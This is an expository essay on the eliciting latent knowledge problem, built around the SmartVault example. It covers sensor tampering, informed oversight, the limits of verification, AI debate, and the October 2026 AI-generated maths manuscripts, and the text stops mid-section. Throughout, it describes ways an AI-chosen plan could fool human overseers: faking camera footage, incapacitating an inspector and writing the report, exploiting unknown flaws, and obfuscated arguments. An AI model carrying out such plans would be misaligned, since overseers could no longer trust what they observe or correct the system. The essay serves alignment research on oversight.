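# Eliciting latent knowledge: harmful plans that are easy for a model to find and hard to explain to people

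## Finding, recognising and explaining a harmful plan

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the open problem in AI safety of getting a trained model to report facts that its computation tracks but its ordinary output does not show. Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a long report for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. The problem comes up when a computer proposes plans too complicated for people to follow, so people have to judge each plan by its predicted results. Those results can be excellent even when nobody would choose the plan if they knew how the results came about.

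### The SmartVault

The standard example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, designed only to protect a diamond from thieves. It is full of sensors and actuators that can work together in complicated ways. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

The core of that system is a *predictor*, which takes in what the camera has shown so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People rate how good the forecasts look. Another model learns to imitate these ratings, and a *search* goes through candidate sequences and picks the one whose forecast rates best. The search is easiest to picture as brute force. A real system would use something faster, such as the tree search in game-playing programs, but Christiano and colleagues think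 that this changes nothing fundamental.

People judge a plan by its forecast, which is all they can understand for all but the simplest action sequences. A forecast that shows the diamond on its pedestal could mean that the vault will stop the thief, that the thief will take the diamond and leave a good fake in its place, or that something will happen to the camera so that it shows a diamond whatever is in the room. The forecast looks the same in all three cases, so people give it the same rating. Making measurements look right without making the world right is called *sensor tampering*.

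Christiano and colleagues favour installing more cameras and telling the raters to pay closer attention, but would not rely on either. A sophisticated enough plan might get past any given set of sensors, so the owner would have to keep buying more equipment to protect the diamond from the security system itself. Sending somebody to look in person only adds another sensor, since in the worst case the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspector's report. One could also refuse to build systems that choose plans nobody understands, but if such systems work very well, somebody will probably build them anyway.

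ELK relies on the forecast being accurate. To predict what a camera will show after it has stopped showing the room, a predictor has to account somewhere for the fact that the camera has stopped doing so. The 2021 report illustrates this by supposing that the predictor works as a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. If the net predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, the values of some of its variables must reflect the tampering, even though the video it outputs does not show it.

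### Four tasks

A system that can find a harmful plan may not be able to tell people what is wrong with it. Finding a plan, recognising that it is harmful, explaining why, and checking the explanation are four different tasks.

Suppose a landlord asks a handyman to get rid of a damp patch on a bedroom wall before the new tenants come round. The handyman tries what he has in his van, and the third tin, a thick waterproof paint, makes the wall look perfect. But the paint stops the water from drying out into the room, and over a few winters the trapped water rots the ends of the floor joists. The handyman found this plan just by trying different products and looking at the wall after each one. Because the wall's appearance was his only test, he doesn't suspect that anything is wrong.

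A moisture meter would detect the damp if someone pushed its pins through the paint. But the reading doesn't explain how evaporation or the joists are involved, and a landlord can trust it without knowing this. A building surveyor can explain where the water comes in, how the bare plaster used to let it out again, and what a sealed surface does to the timber behind it. The landlord may follow every sentence and still be unable to choose between her and a rival surveyor who blames condensation and says the paint is fine. If she offers to lift a floorboard, he can easily check her explanation by looking at the joist, but not every explanation can be checked so directly.

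In the SmartVault, the predictor and the search find the harmful plan, but nothing in the original design recognises it as harmful. Christiano and colleagues want to add a way to recognise it, which would play roughly the role of the moisture meter. If the owner could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an honest "no", she could reject the plan without learning how the tampering works or anything more about the model's inner workings. People may fall behind in explaining and checking plans. The *explanation gap* is the distance between what a model can produce and what people, with AI help, can come to understand and check. A wide gap does not by itself mean that harmful plans are hard to recognise, just as a landlord can use the meter without knowing building physics.

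### What makes a plan harmful

In this section, a plan is *harmful* if it looks good on everything people can observe, but they would reject it if they knew what it does. A plan whose forecast shows a thief walking out with the diamond is bad but not harmful in this sense, because people can see the theft and turn the plan down. Even a very obscure plan is not harmful if people would be content with it once they understood it.

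The definition leaves out intent. Some of the literature calls such plans "malicious solutions", which suggests a motive. The handyman had none, and a search that ranks forecasts can return a harmful plan without one, because a plan that fools the camera scores just as well as a plan that stops the thief. Christiano and colleagues do worry about AI systems that disempower people deliberately, and they say that every counterexample they use traces back to a situation of that kind. But they also observe that whether a camera is showing what is in the room is a factual question, which can be settled without deciding what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying".

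Some harmful plans fall outside the scope of ELK, at least in the form that the 2021 report concentrates on. That form, "narrow" elicitation, covers questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose answers would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what had happened. Suppose someone replaces a chair with an identical one. "It's the same chair, nothing has happened to it" is plainly false, even if the swap relied on principles that no human understands, so a narrow solution must not give that answer. It need not describe the swap, and Christiano and colleagues would even accept "it happened by chance" as an account of how the new chair got there.

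*Eliciting latent knowledge* gives the example of a ten-second advertisement, chosen with superhuman care by someone who wants the world full of paperclips. Five years after seeing it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes his time to making them. Nothing looks wrong at any point, to him or to anyone watching. The plan is harmful in the sense above because he would have rejected it had he known beforehand what it would do to him, but the model gives no false answer to any straightforward question about the world. For such cases, *Eliciting latent knowledge* tentatively proposes a separate approach, which is to compare many futures that look equally good in advance and distrust the unusual one in which the viewer ends up loving paperclips.

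### What ELK asks for, and what it means for a model to "know"

Christiano and colleagues also state the problem more precisely. They start with an ordinary model *M* and a loss function, which measures how badly *M* does at its task and which training minimises. A solution consists of a modified model *M⁺* and a modified way of training it. *M⁺* does what *M* does and can then answer a question *Q* in plain language. The part added to answer questions is called the *reporter*.

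Some of the requirements are about computation and performance. Training *M⁺* should take a similar amount of computation to training *M*. It should run in similar time and do about as well at the original task when nobody asks it anything. The solution has to be *competitive*, meaning that it takes little more computation than training the same system without the safety method, because otherwise anyone in a hurry will use *M*.

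The central requirement is that when *M⁺* gives answer *A*, there is no other answer *A′* that it unambiguously "knows" to be better. This is weaker than requiring the answer to be true. If a thief fools the predictor as well as the owner, a reporter that repeats the predictor's mistake still meets the requirement. The requirement is hard to enforce because two kinds of reporter can give the same answers in training. A direct translator reads its answers off the predictor's own representation of the world, while a human simulator says what a person would conclude from the video.

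A great deal now hangs on the word "knows". The report says openly that it has no formal definition, and its authors do not really expect one until somebody has solved the problem. They get by without one by working through counterexamples. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which the trained model would give a bad answer despite knowing better. The breaker has to argue for three things:

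- **The model understands the question.** It is enough if the model can predict what people would say about more or less any hypothetical case that clarifies the words.
- **The answer is unambiguously wrong.** The question concerns something concrete, and the case is a central one. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs away with it will do. Somebody who replaces its carbon atoms one by one over many years will not.
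- **The model knows that the answer is wrong.** This is most plausible when the model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event and at the same time denies that the event took place.

For knowledge itself the report offers a longer list of signs. Write *Z* for the fact that *Q* is about. In a good counterexample:

1. *Q* is plainly about *Z*, in the case at hand and in all the relevant training cases.
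2. *A* and *A′* are very different answers.
3. *Z* has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
4. The model can predict how people talk about *Z*, including in hypothetical cases, and it would answer correctly wherever people could work out *Z* for themselves, if doing so lowered its loss.
5. *Z* matters to the loss, in the sense that the best output depends on it.
6. Some feature of the model's computation goes reliably with *Z*, and the model gets a lower loss because it does.
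7. In this particular case, thanks to that same feature, the model's output does much better in the real world, where *A′* is right, than it would in a world where *A* was the better answer.

The report describes a robber who puts a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and escapes. The screen then rips. Let *Z* be the presence of the screen, and suppose that the predictor forecasts the rip. The predictor must then contain something that correlates with the screen's presence, and its forecast is accurate because of it. Without a screen, a forecast of ripping would have been badly wrong. If the reporter says that nothing is in front of the camera, it would be strange to attribute this to ignorance.

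The diamond is a harder case. If the screen is perfect and never rips, the video is the same whether or not the diamond is behind it, so a model trained only to predict video gains nothing by tracking whether the diamond is there. It therefore matters which question the owner asks, because "Is something in front of the camera?" can satisfy the whole list while "Is the diamond there?" fails items 5 to 7. That failure does not prove that the model is ignorant of the diamond, since Christiano and colleagues do not offer the signs as necessary conditions. The owner also does not strictly need the second answer, because a screen is reason enough to reject the plan.

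When there are no more signs to go on, the report says, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". It describes this as unsatisfying but tolerable for now. Every method it considers fails in some case where, according to the report, hardly anyone would dispute that the model knew better. The report describes finding a method whose failures were debatable as real progress.

### Informed oversight

Christiano wrote about an earlier version of this question in 2016, calling it the *informed oversight problem*. One agent acts, another scores the action, and the score is supposed to reflect how good the action really is. A March 2016 entry on LessWrong, a forum for writing about rationality and AI, presents this as difficult even when the overseer is the more capable of the two. In Christiano's early example, the overseer wants original art and cannot distinguish it from plagiarism. An artist can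 copy a picture after seeing only that one, but the overseer may need to have seen every picture to catch the copy. Being cleverer does not help the overseer much, but knowing what the artist had looked at would settle whether the picture was copied.

The LessWrong entry therefore discusses showing the overseer the agent's thought processes along with its action, so that the overseer could use all the information the agent had. This requires the overseer to understand something about how the agent's mind is structured, and according to the entry, a method that assumes less would be preferable.

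The same year, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) listed informed oversight as one of eight topics in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their version of the problem makes the agent partly responsible for oversight, since the aim is to train a system to act in ways that help an intelligent overseer assess it accurately. Another topic is how to give a system goals about the state of its environment instead of its sensory data. Christiano and colleagues later proposed ELK as a possible approach to that problem.

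Some people did not see plagiarised art as a pressing danger. A later example with higher stakes is an agent that defends a computer system against attackers. Even if the overseer watches every bit that crosses an interface, they may learn almost nothing about whether the agent is causing trouble.

A rule that gives a low score to any action the overseer cannot understand has two problems. It is unclear what the rule would permit, because every action has some consequences that nobody understands. The rule could also exclude very useful actions, because some actions work well for reasons that are extremely hard to discover. Christiano has given the example of an AI that proposes building a particle accelerator in a certain way and supports the design with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can keep refusing and lose a large part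 of what the AI could have done for them.

There are three main views about what an overseer needs to do better than that. The first is that AI systems should explain their plans in steps that people can follow and check, with help from other AI systems if needed. The second is that a verdict without reasons is enough, and that a *classifier*, any learned function that returns a label or score such as "harmful", can provide it. The third is that oversight should formally compare *mechanisms*, the chains of computation through which a model arrives at particular predictions, and flag a plan if the diamond appears in the model's forecast for a different reason than usual.

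## Why a search can find plans that people cannot understand

All three views of oversight deal with plans produced by a search. A search can pick a plan without understanding it, and that is enough to produce many harmful plans. Why people have trouble recognising those plans is a separate question.

### Selection alone is enough

Suppose the SmartVault's search goes through a million candidate plans. Twenty of them keep the diamond safe. Another 180 only make it look safe, by leaving a fake on the pedestal or tampering with the camera. The remaining 999,800 visibly fail. These numbers are invented for illustration.

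Of 1,000,000 possible plans, 180 are harmful, 20 are good and the rest are useless, so a plan drawn at random would be harmful less than twice in 10,000 draws. The search doesn't aim at harm, but it discards only plans that look bad. This removes the 999,800 useless plans and leaves the 180 harmful ones, because people give them the same rating as the 20 good ones. If the search then accepts any plan that looks good, the owner ends up with a harmful plan nine times in ten.

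If *s* safe plans and *h* harmful ones look good, the chance that the search picks a harmful one is *h*/(*h* + *s*). This chance does not depend on the total number of candidates, so searching ten million plans of the same kind does not change it. Better sensors reduce the risk but can leave much of it. If new cameras expose 90 per cent of the deceptive plans, 18 remain beside the 20 safe ones, and the search still picks a harmful plan 47 per cent of the time. If only one deceptive plan goes undetected, the risk is still 1 in 21.

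The calculation assumes that all 200 plans look equally good, but they may not. A real defence might leave broken glass on the floor, while faked footage shows a spotless room. If the raters prefer the spotless room, a search that takes the highest-rated plan will choose a fake every time. For a weak system, though, the ratio of 180 to 20 may be far too pessimistic, because such a system might find it easier to lock a door than to fool a camera. Christiano and colleagues have much stronger systems in mind.

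Selection explains how harmful plans get chosen, but not why people who had all 200 plans in front of them could not sort the harmful ones from the rest. The 2021 report on ELK gives four reasons, each a difficulty that remains after people have dealt with the previous one.

### A hypothesis the observer did not think of

Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find. A trusted human operator tries to fool a human observer. The operator thinks for a while, comes up with flaws 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around flaw 9. The observer is just as able, but happens to think of flaws 12, 17 and 90. The observer sees no sign that anyone has exploited those, and so concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera.

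The observer could easily follow the operator's explanation of flaw 9. But the operator needed only one flaw that worked and chose this one, while the observer had to guess which flaw the operator had chosen.

More time or more experts would close this gap, because people already have the knowledge they need. Checking for a hundred flaws takes 100 checks per plan, or 20,000 checks for the 200 plans that look good. If a plan can combine flaws, there are also 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples to consider. An AI assistant that worked through such a list without lapses would be a great help.

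More time would not always be enough for a person to understand a plan. Christiano and colleagues point out that the number of things an observer might have to consider generally grows exponentially. For example, a person can write a message and encrypt it quickly, but an identical person who sees only the encrypted version would need exponentially long to work out what it said, so more time would help only in principle.

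### A fact that nobody knows

A more capable system could also use an attack that nobody has listed. In the report's example, the attack exploits a fact about transistors. Conditions that look harmless to people corrupt the computer's memory, for physical reasons that people do not understand.

People would not find this attack by thinking harder about the known flaws or by hiring more software engineers, since the engineers all lack the same fact. Christiano and colleagues add that a human operator who set off the attack would probably do so by chance, and would be as surprised as anyone watching.

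Research closes the gap. The report uses "doing science" for all the ordinary ways people improve their picture of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment. AI systems could make this much faster, though there are serious doubts about whether people could trust them in that role. Christiano and colleagues set those doubts aside and assume that methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, work as well as anyone could hope. People could then learn about the transistor effect and check plans for it.

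Discovering the effect differs from going through known flaws because people have to do it only once. It might take years, but afterwards every overseer can look the effect up. The difficulty is knowing where to look, because people have little reason to study an effect that occurs under innocuous-looking conditions.

### Gradient descent against science

If assisted science can supply any missing fact, people could in principle keep using it until they had learned all of the predictor's latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues doubt that people would have the resources to do this.

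Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which changes a model's numerical parameters in many small steps that reduce its errors. Nobody has to be able to state what the model learned in any of these steps. Science also improves predictions, but through changes that people understand, such as accepting an argument or abandoning a theory after an experiment. Because the two processes are so different, some kinds of knowledge may take less effort to reach through science and others through gradient descent.

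The report uses AlphaFold, a program that predicts how proteins fold, as an example. One could train a more powerful successor, or try to train a model that breaks down and explains why a particular protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues find it very plausible that the explaining model would cost significantly more. They imagine a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks on biological data, and in which people may know nothing about these networks except that their predictions are good.

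The effect on the SmartVault depends on how much computation the owner can use for safety. Suppose training the predictor takes 100 units of computation, and the owner can use another 10 for safety. If teaching people everything the predictor has learned would take 500 units, 10 units will be enough to teach them only a small part of it. The search still uses everything the predictor has learned. When it returns a plan that relies on something people haven't been taught, the plan will look fine to them and to the assistants who taught them.

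This is an argument from plausibility, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. Someone could refute it by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can learn, without using many more resources. Christiano and colleagues leave that possibility open but know of no such argument. They also don't prove that science would fall short, and their protein example is a thought experiment about future resource needs, not a measurement.

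Time, experts and AI help would all narrow this gap, but people would have to repeat the work for every new model, and it might cost several times as much as the model.

### Why the solution has to be cheap

One response is that developers should pay to explain what a model knows, even if this costs five times as much as training it. A careful developer could spend the money and wait.

Not every developer would be so careful, which is why Christiano and colleagues ask for a competitive solution, one cheap enough that developers have little reason to skip it. Ideally, they say, its cost would grow more slowly than the cost of training. For example, if the extra cost grew with the square root of the training cost, a method that added 10 per cent to the cost of one training run would add only 1 per cent to a run that cost a hundred times as much.

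How much this requirement matters depends on how one expects people to develop AI. Christiano and colleagues want a method that would still work if AI progressed quickly and humanity's response was uncoordinated. If the leading developers could agree to wait until they understood their models, slow science would be little more than a reason for delay. Christiano and colleagues also mention a milder possibility, in which people use gradient descent only to train models of limited scope and never to learn one big, incomprehensible model of the world. They set this possibility aside without refuting it because they are concerned with the worst case.

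### Ontology mismatch

*Imitative generalization*, a speculative proposal that the report discusses, tries to give people the predictor's knowledge using only as much computation as the predictor needs. A computer searches for the change to the human picture of the world that would let people, with AI help, make the best predictions. People then adopt the new picture and use it to operate the vault and say what happened there. The hope is that the change would add some physics of transistors and leave the meanings of "diamond" and "robber" unchanged.

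In the worst case, the best picture of the world does not include the concepts of diamonds or robbers at all. An *ontology mismatch* occurs when the model's concepts do not match the ones people use.

Some mismatches between how the owner and the predictor represent the world are harmless. The owner may think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor represents what is at each point in space. A short procedure can convert the predictor's representation into the owner's by searching the points for the diamond and checking which of the owner's options covers its location. The conversion is harder if the predictor represents only atoms. The predictor could also work at a higher level than people do, forecasting events from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through a society, without representing what any individual believes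 or wants.

Christiano and colleagues find the physics examples useful but do not expect the real problem to look like them. They think that if such a case did occur, human science might compete unusually well with gradient descent, and the translation would probably be fairly easy to find. They worry far more about messy mismatches, in which the model's knowledge contains nothing a person would recognise as a concept. It might consist of correlations that capture real regularities but have no hierarchy, or of rules of thumb about how to think that cannot be separated from particular beliefs. They note that people can recognise some of the structures inside large language models but not many of the others. The word "diamond" could also remain in the new picture of the world with a different meaning, which is worse if nobody notices.

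More data and better predictions do not help people understand the new picture, since it already predicts as well as any that people could find. More time might help. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the simulation's code, a computer that can run it, and software that turns the result into video. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules in that code unaided. Finding ourselves in the running simulation might take only a few years, because the right match between its quantities and everyday things could be obvious once somebody found it.

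Christiano and colleagues find this encouraging but not sufficient. They want to describe a procedure that people could use to tell a correct translation from one that merely gives believable answers, whatever the model looks like inside. Nobody would have to carry it out in practice, but it should work if people had enough time. Without it, experts and AI assistants can keep proposing translations but cannot choose between them, so nobody can estimate how hard it would be to close the gap. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues could not say whether this problem made up 5 or 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

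### Whether checking is easier than finding

People only have to check the plans, and many researchers assume that checking a plan is easier than coming up with one. For some tasks, checking is clearly easier. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the more extreme example of multiplying two 1000-digit prime numbers. It is practically impossible for anyone else to recover the primes from the product, but a proposed answer takes a split second to check.

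Both tasks have a short *certificate*, which is evidence that lets anyone quickly confirm the answer. For the Sudoku it is the completed grid, and for the product it is the two primes. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are hard to solve, though nobody has proved it. But we can learn little from this about how hard checking is in general, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

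Outside that class, checking a solution can be harder than finding one. For example, a beginning programmer can write a program that stops, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

An overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program, because they can ask for another if the first is too hard to check. This works well when there are many checkable answers and nothing selects for the checker's mistakes. But a search does select for them, even if nobody intends it to, because it continues until a plan passes, and bad plans that the checker tends to mistake for good ones will pass. Requiring plans to be easy to check also has a drawback, which Christiano's particle accelerator example illustrates.

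Oversight depends on showing that a plan does no harm, which requires accounting for everything the plan does, including effects that nobody thought to check. Showing that a plan is harmful may take only a sentence, such as "the diamond on the pedestal is glass", and a way to test it. Similarly, one completed grid is enough to prove that a Sudoku has a solution, but proving that it has none requires ruling out every possible grid.

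Sweeping claims sometimes have short proofs. For example, an electrician can be confident that a circuit will not carry more than a certain current, whatever people plug into it, because it has a fuse. An engineer could similarly design a vault plan with safeguards that make it easy to certify. A plan that a search picked because of its video has no such safeguards designed into it, and there may be no short proof that it is harmless. Training AI systems to criticise or debate plans takes advantage of the fact that showing a plan is harmful is easier than showing it is harmless, since a critic only has to point at the harm. But there may also be harmful plans that no efficient algorithm can tell from safe ones.

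Even when checking a plan is easier than finding it, overseers may be unable to check the plans an AI system finds, because the system may be able to do far more work than they can. Suppose that checking a plan takes a hundredth of the work of finding it, and that the system can do ten thousand times as much work as its overseers. Checking the hardest plans it can find would then take a hundred times as much work as the overseers can do.

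### Wentworth and Christiano

The alignment theorist John Wentworth thinks this premise may be his main disagreement with Christiano. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he looks for the smallest change to his own beliefs that would make them mostly resemble Christiano's. His best guess is that he would have to believe that solutions to problems are generally "easy" to verify in some sense. Christiano has sometimes summarised his view as "verification is easier than generation", but Wentworth suspects that Christiano's underlying intuition is somewhat stronger than that. Wentworth notes that he is describing the difference in his own terms, not Christiano's.

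The argument for Wentworth's side is that easy checks miss some of the properties that matter. A buyer can see in seconds that an office chair has five wheels and a lever, but finding out whether it will hurt someone's back takes months, and the buyer may never trace the pain to the chair. If people delegate work to AI systems and keep whatever passes the easy checks, they will get work that has the easily checked properties but may lack the others.

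Both sides can find support in software. Wei observes that a team of engineers may need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, while anyone can quickly verify that the site works. But suppose a company outsources part of an app and gets back a large amount of code. It wants to know whether the code does what the company needs and whether it has security holes. Trying out the app answers much of the first question but hardly any of the second. Formal tools can check such things, but stating exactly what the code should do can take as much work as writing it, and a good security engineer would still be suspicious of the tools' assumptions.

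Readers who know Christiano's work objected that he does not think verification is generally easy. They said he considers hiring difficult, for example, because it is hard to verify whether somebody is good at a job. Others thought the premise was sounder than Wentworth allows. They argued that people are much better at judging results than at producing them, as the number of critics in the world suggests, and that one can often check part of a plan without carrying out the whole. The easily checked properties may not be the only ones that matter, but people would be in more danger if those were hard to check too.

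Christiano's position in the ELK report is more conditional than the slogan. In the report's SmartVault example, people cannot verify what they care about by looking carefully. The hope that people could quickly recognise the right translation of a model's concepts assumes that this translation is easier to check than to find. Christiano and his colleagues decline to rely on that assumption until someone can explain how the checking would work. This suggests that the disagreement is less about verification in general than about how many of the properties people care about have a usable check, which neither side has counted.

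### Checking without understanding: the October 2026 manuscripts

Mathematics has the best checks of any subject. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, which was a large test of how much those checks can catch. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took roughly as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

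Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Someone who trusts Lean has to read only the definitions and the statement of the theorem. With some of these manuscripts, they could not have followed the proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor.

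The model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, had come out a month earlier and allows a rough comparison of finding, checking and understanding. OpenAI's figures, as given in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, are about 88 hours to develop the solution and 17 hours to formalise and verify it. Checking was therefore about five times faster than finding. It still took much longer than Cook's split second, but the 17 hours include translating the proof into Lean. Understanding took longer than either. Two months after the release, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, mathematicians were still trying to follow the proof, which they thought was worth the effort because of the Lean version.

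People had to check proofs that had no formal version by reading them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) covers the first withdrawals. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones. Mint adds that OpenAI also revised 14 others. By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a formal version in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he was concerned about the remaining proofs, some of which he thought would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

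A formal check also covers only what is in the file. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean version and found that the two did not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, but not the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The mathematics is therefore probably sound, but readers could not rely on the Lean check to verify the proof in the paper. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI believe machine-made arguments do not remove the need for human understanding.

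Still, people trust the result in the Lean files without being able to follow it. They have good reason to, because mathematicians can state exactly what they want to know, which is whether a given statement follows from given assumptions. Everyone can agree on the statement beforehand, even if the proof runs to hundreds of pages.

Nobody can yet do this for "harmless". Suppose the SmartVault's owner wants a theorem that if the vault carries out a certain plan, the diamond will stay on its pedestal and nobody will get hurt. People would have to write the proof's assumptions about how the building, its electronics, the thieves and the bystanders behave. A plan that used the unknown transistor effect could pass the check because those assumptions would leave the effect out. The owner could instead use the predictor as the description of the world, since its forecasts already take the effect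 into account. But then somebody would have to identify which of the predictor's variables represent a diamond on a pedestal or a person getting hurt, and an ontology mismatch makes that translation hard to find.

Engineers can state and prove narrower properties, for instance that a program never writes to a certain part of memory. Each proof rules out some of the 180 harmful plans, but a plan can satisfy every proven property and still succeed by persuading the night guard to open the door.

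## The view that AI can explain its plans to people, and the limits of argument

Suppose the SmartVault's search returns a plan that works by persuading the night guard to open the door. The owner has proved a dozen things about the plan, but none about the guard. If someone tells her "this plan only works if the guard opens the door", she will understand at once and can reject it. The first view of oversight is that AI systems should give people explanations like this. People would approve a plan only if one AI system had explained it in terms they could follow and another had tried hard to find a flaw in it and failed.

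### The case for explanation

A search gets past a human overseer because it can try many more plans than the overseer can examine. An AI critic can work at the same scale as the search. Developers can build the critic from the same model as the planner, so it has the same knowledge from the start and improves whenever the planner does. The critic's side of the argument is also easier, because it has to point out only one harm.

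The owner can check the critic's claims herself. If its explanation mentions the guard, she can read the step of the plan that involves him, whereas a classifier's verdict comes with no reasons for her to check. An explanation also helps her fix the plan, for example by keeping the new locks and leaving out the phone call to the guard.

Barnes and Christiano write in *Debate update* that if a model recommends a plan because it expects certain results, it should also tell people what those results are. A supervisor who knew everything the model knew could then foresee when a plan would cause harm and train the model not to propose such plans.

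The best-known method of this kind is debate. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, debate would solve outer alignment (the problem of giving an AI system the right objective to learn) if developers also had good human input, guarantees that training explores enough possibilities, and a solution to *obfuscated arguments*. These are long arguments that reach a wrong conclusion through a faulty step that neither side can locate.

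### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a game with two debaters and a human judge:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
5. Training rewards each debater for winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

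The debates are for training. Once the debaters have learned to play well, people can use their opening answers without holding a debate.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) give an example from software in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater writes a large change to a program and the other reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer traces the function step by step to show that it doesn't. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library, saying that the library behaves differently. The programmer quotes the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the version in use does not match it. The judge can look up the version without having to understand the rest of the code.

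This debate is short because the debaters follow a single line of argument. The full case for the change would cover every function and every input, and would be far too long to read. Irving and colleagues hope that one path through it, chosen by two strong opponents, is good evidence about the whole. They compare this to an amateur watching two Go professionals play one game. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can see who won, and the winner is probably the better player.

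The hope depends on the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". "AI safety via debate" says that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical matter.

### The theorem and its unlimited debaters

Irving and colleagues also have a mathematical result about which questions a judge could settle with the help of debaters. They replace the human judge with *H*, a procedure that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Which questions *H* could settle depends on how many statements the debaters can make.

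| Statements | The answer to question *q* is "yes" if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) accepts | P |
| One | there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) accepts | NP |
| Two | there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | the pattern "there is an *x*, for every *y*" continues to the end | PSPACE |

In a debate with one statement, a debater called Alice offers *x* and the judge checks it, as with a completed Sudoku. In a debate with two, her opponent Bob looks for a *y* that refutes her *x*. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play over polynomially many statements gives the right answer. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

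Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can do this. There are 168 primes up to 1,000. Suppose Alice claims there are 169, with 95 up to 500 and 74 above 500. The 95 is right, but there are only 73 primes above 500, so Bob challenges the 74. Alice has to split it between two smaller ranges, and at least one of her new counts is wrong again. After about ten such steps, she is claiming that a single number, such as 553, is prime. The judge divides it by 7, gets 79, and rules against her.

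The judge has only done some addition and checked one number, but Bob has done much more work because he had to know the true count in each range to see which count to challenge. This is easy for numbers up to 1,000, but for 100-digit numbers, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take on the order of 10⁵⁰ steps, which no real debater could carry out.

The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly. It also assumes a judge who never misapplies *H*. Irving and colleagues describe the mathematics as an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Their one experiment used a simple image classifier as the judge. The debaters argued about a handwritten digit by revealing six of its pixels, which raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. The debaters could choose misleading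 pixels but could not falsify them. Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if debaters cannot falsify the evidence they reveal.

A debate also has to end with a statement that the judge can assess from what they already know. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning, which debate is meant to verify, from knowledge that comes from generalising over data. Imitative generalization, also known as "learning the prior", is meant for the second kind. If its search for better human beliefs found the unknown fact about transistors, a judge who accepted that fact could follow a debate about a plan that exploits it. If the search produced millions of pages, debate could help people find and apply the relevant ones. Imitative generalization could still fail if the model's ontology doesn't match the human one.

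### Recognising a flaw and putting it into words

A critic is useful to people only if it can tell them what it has noticed. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this with language models at OpenAI. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a short passage, such as the setting of a story. In one example, the summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention that the kingdom was in a video game.

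People found about 50 per cent more flaws in the summaries when they could read a model's critiques. With the critiques, people also found the intended flaw in deliberately misleading summaries 50 per cent more often.

Saunders and colleagues then compared three abilities. *Generation* is writing an answer. *Discrimination* is saying whether an answer has a flaw, yes or no. *Critique* is pointing to the flaw in words. They trained one model on all three tasks together, so that the critic should know about any mistake that the writer of the answer knew about. For discrimination they used the probabilities that the model gave to the two words:

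score = Pr(yes) / (Pr(yes) + Pr(no)).

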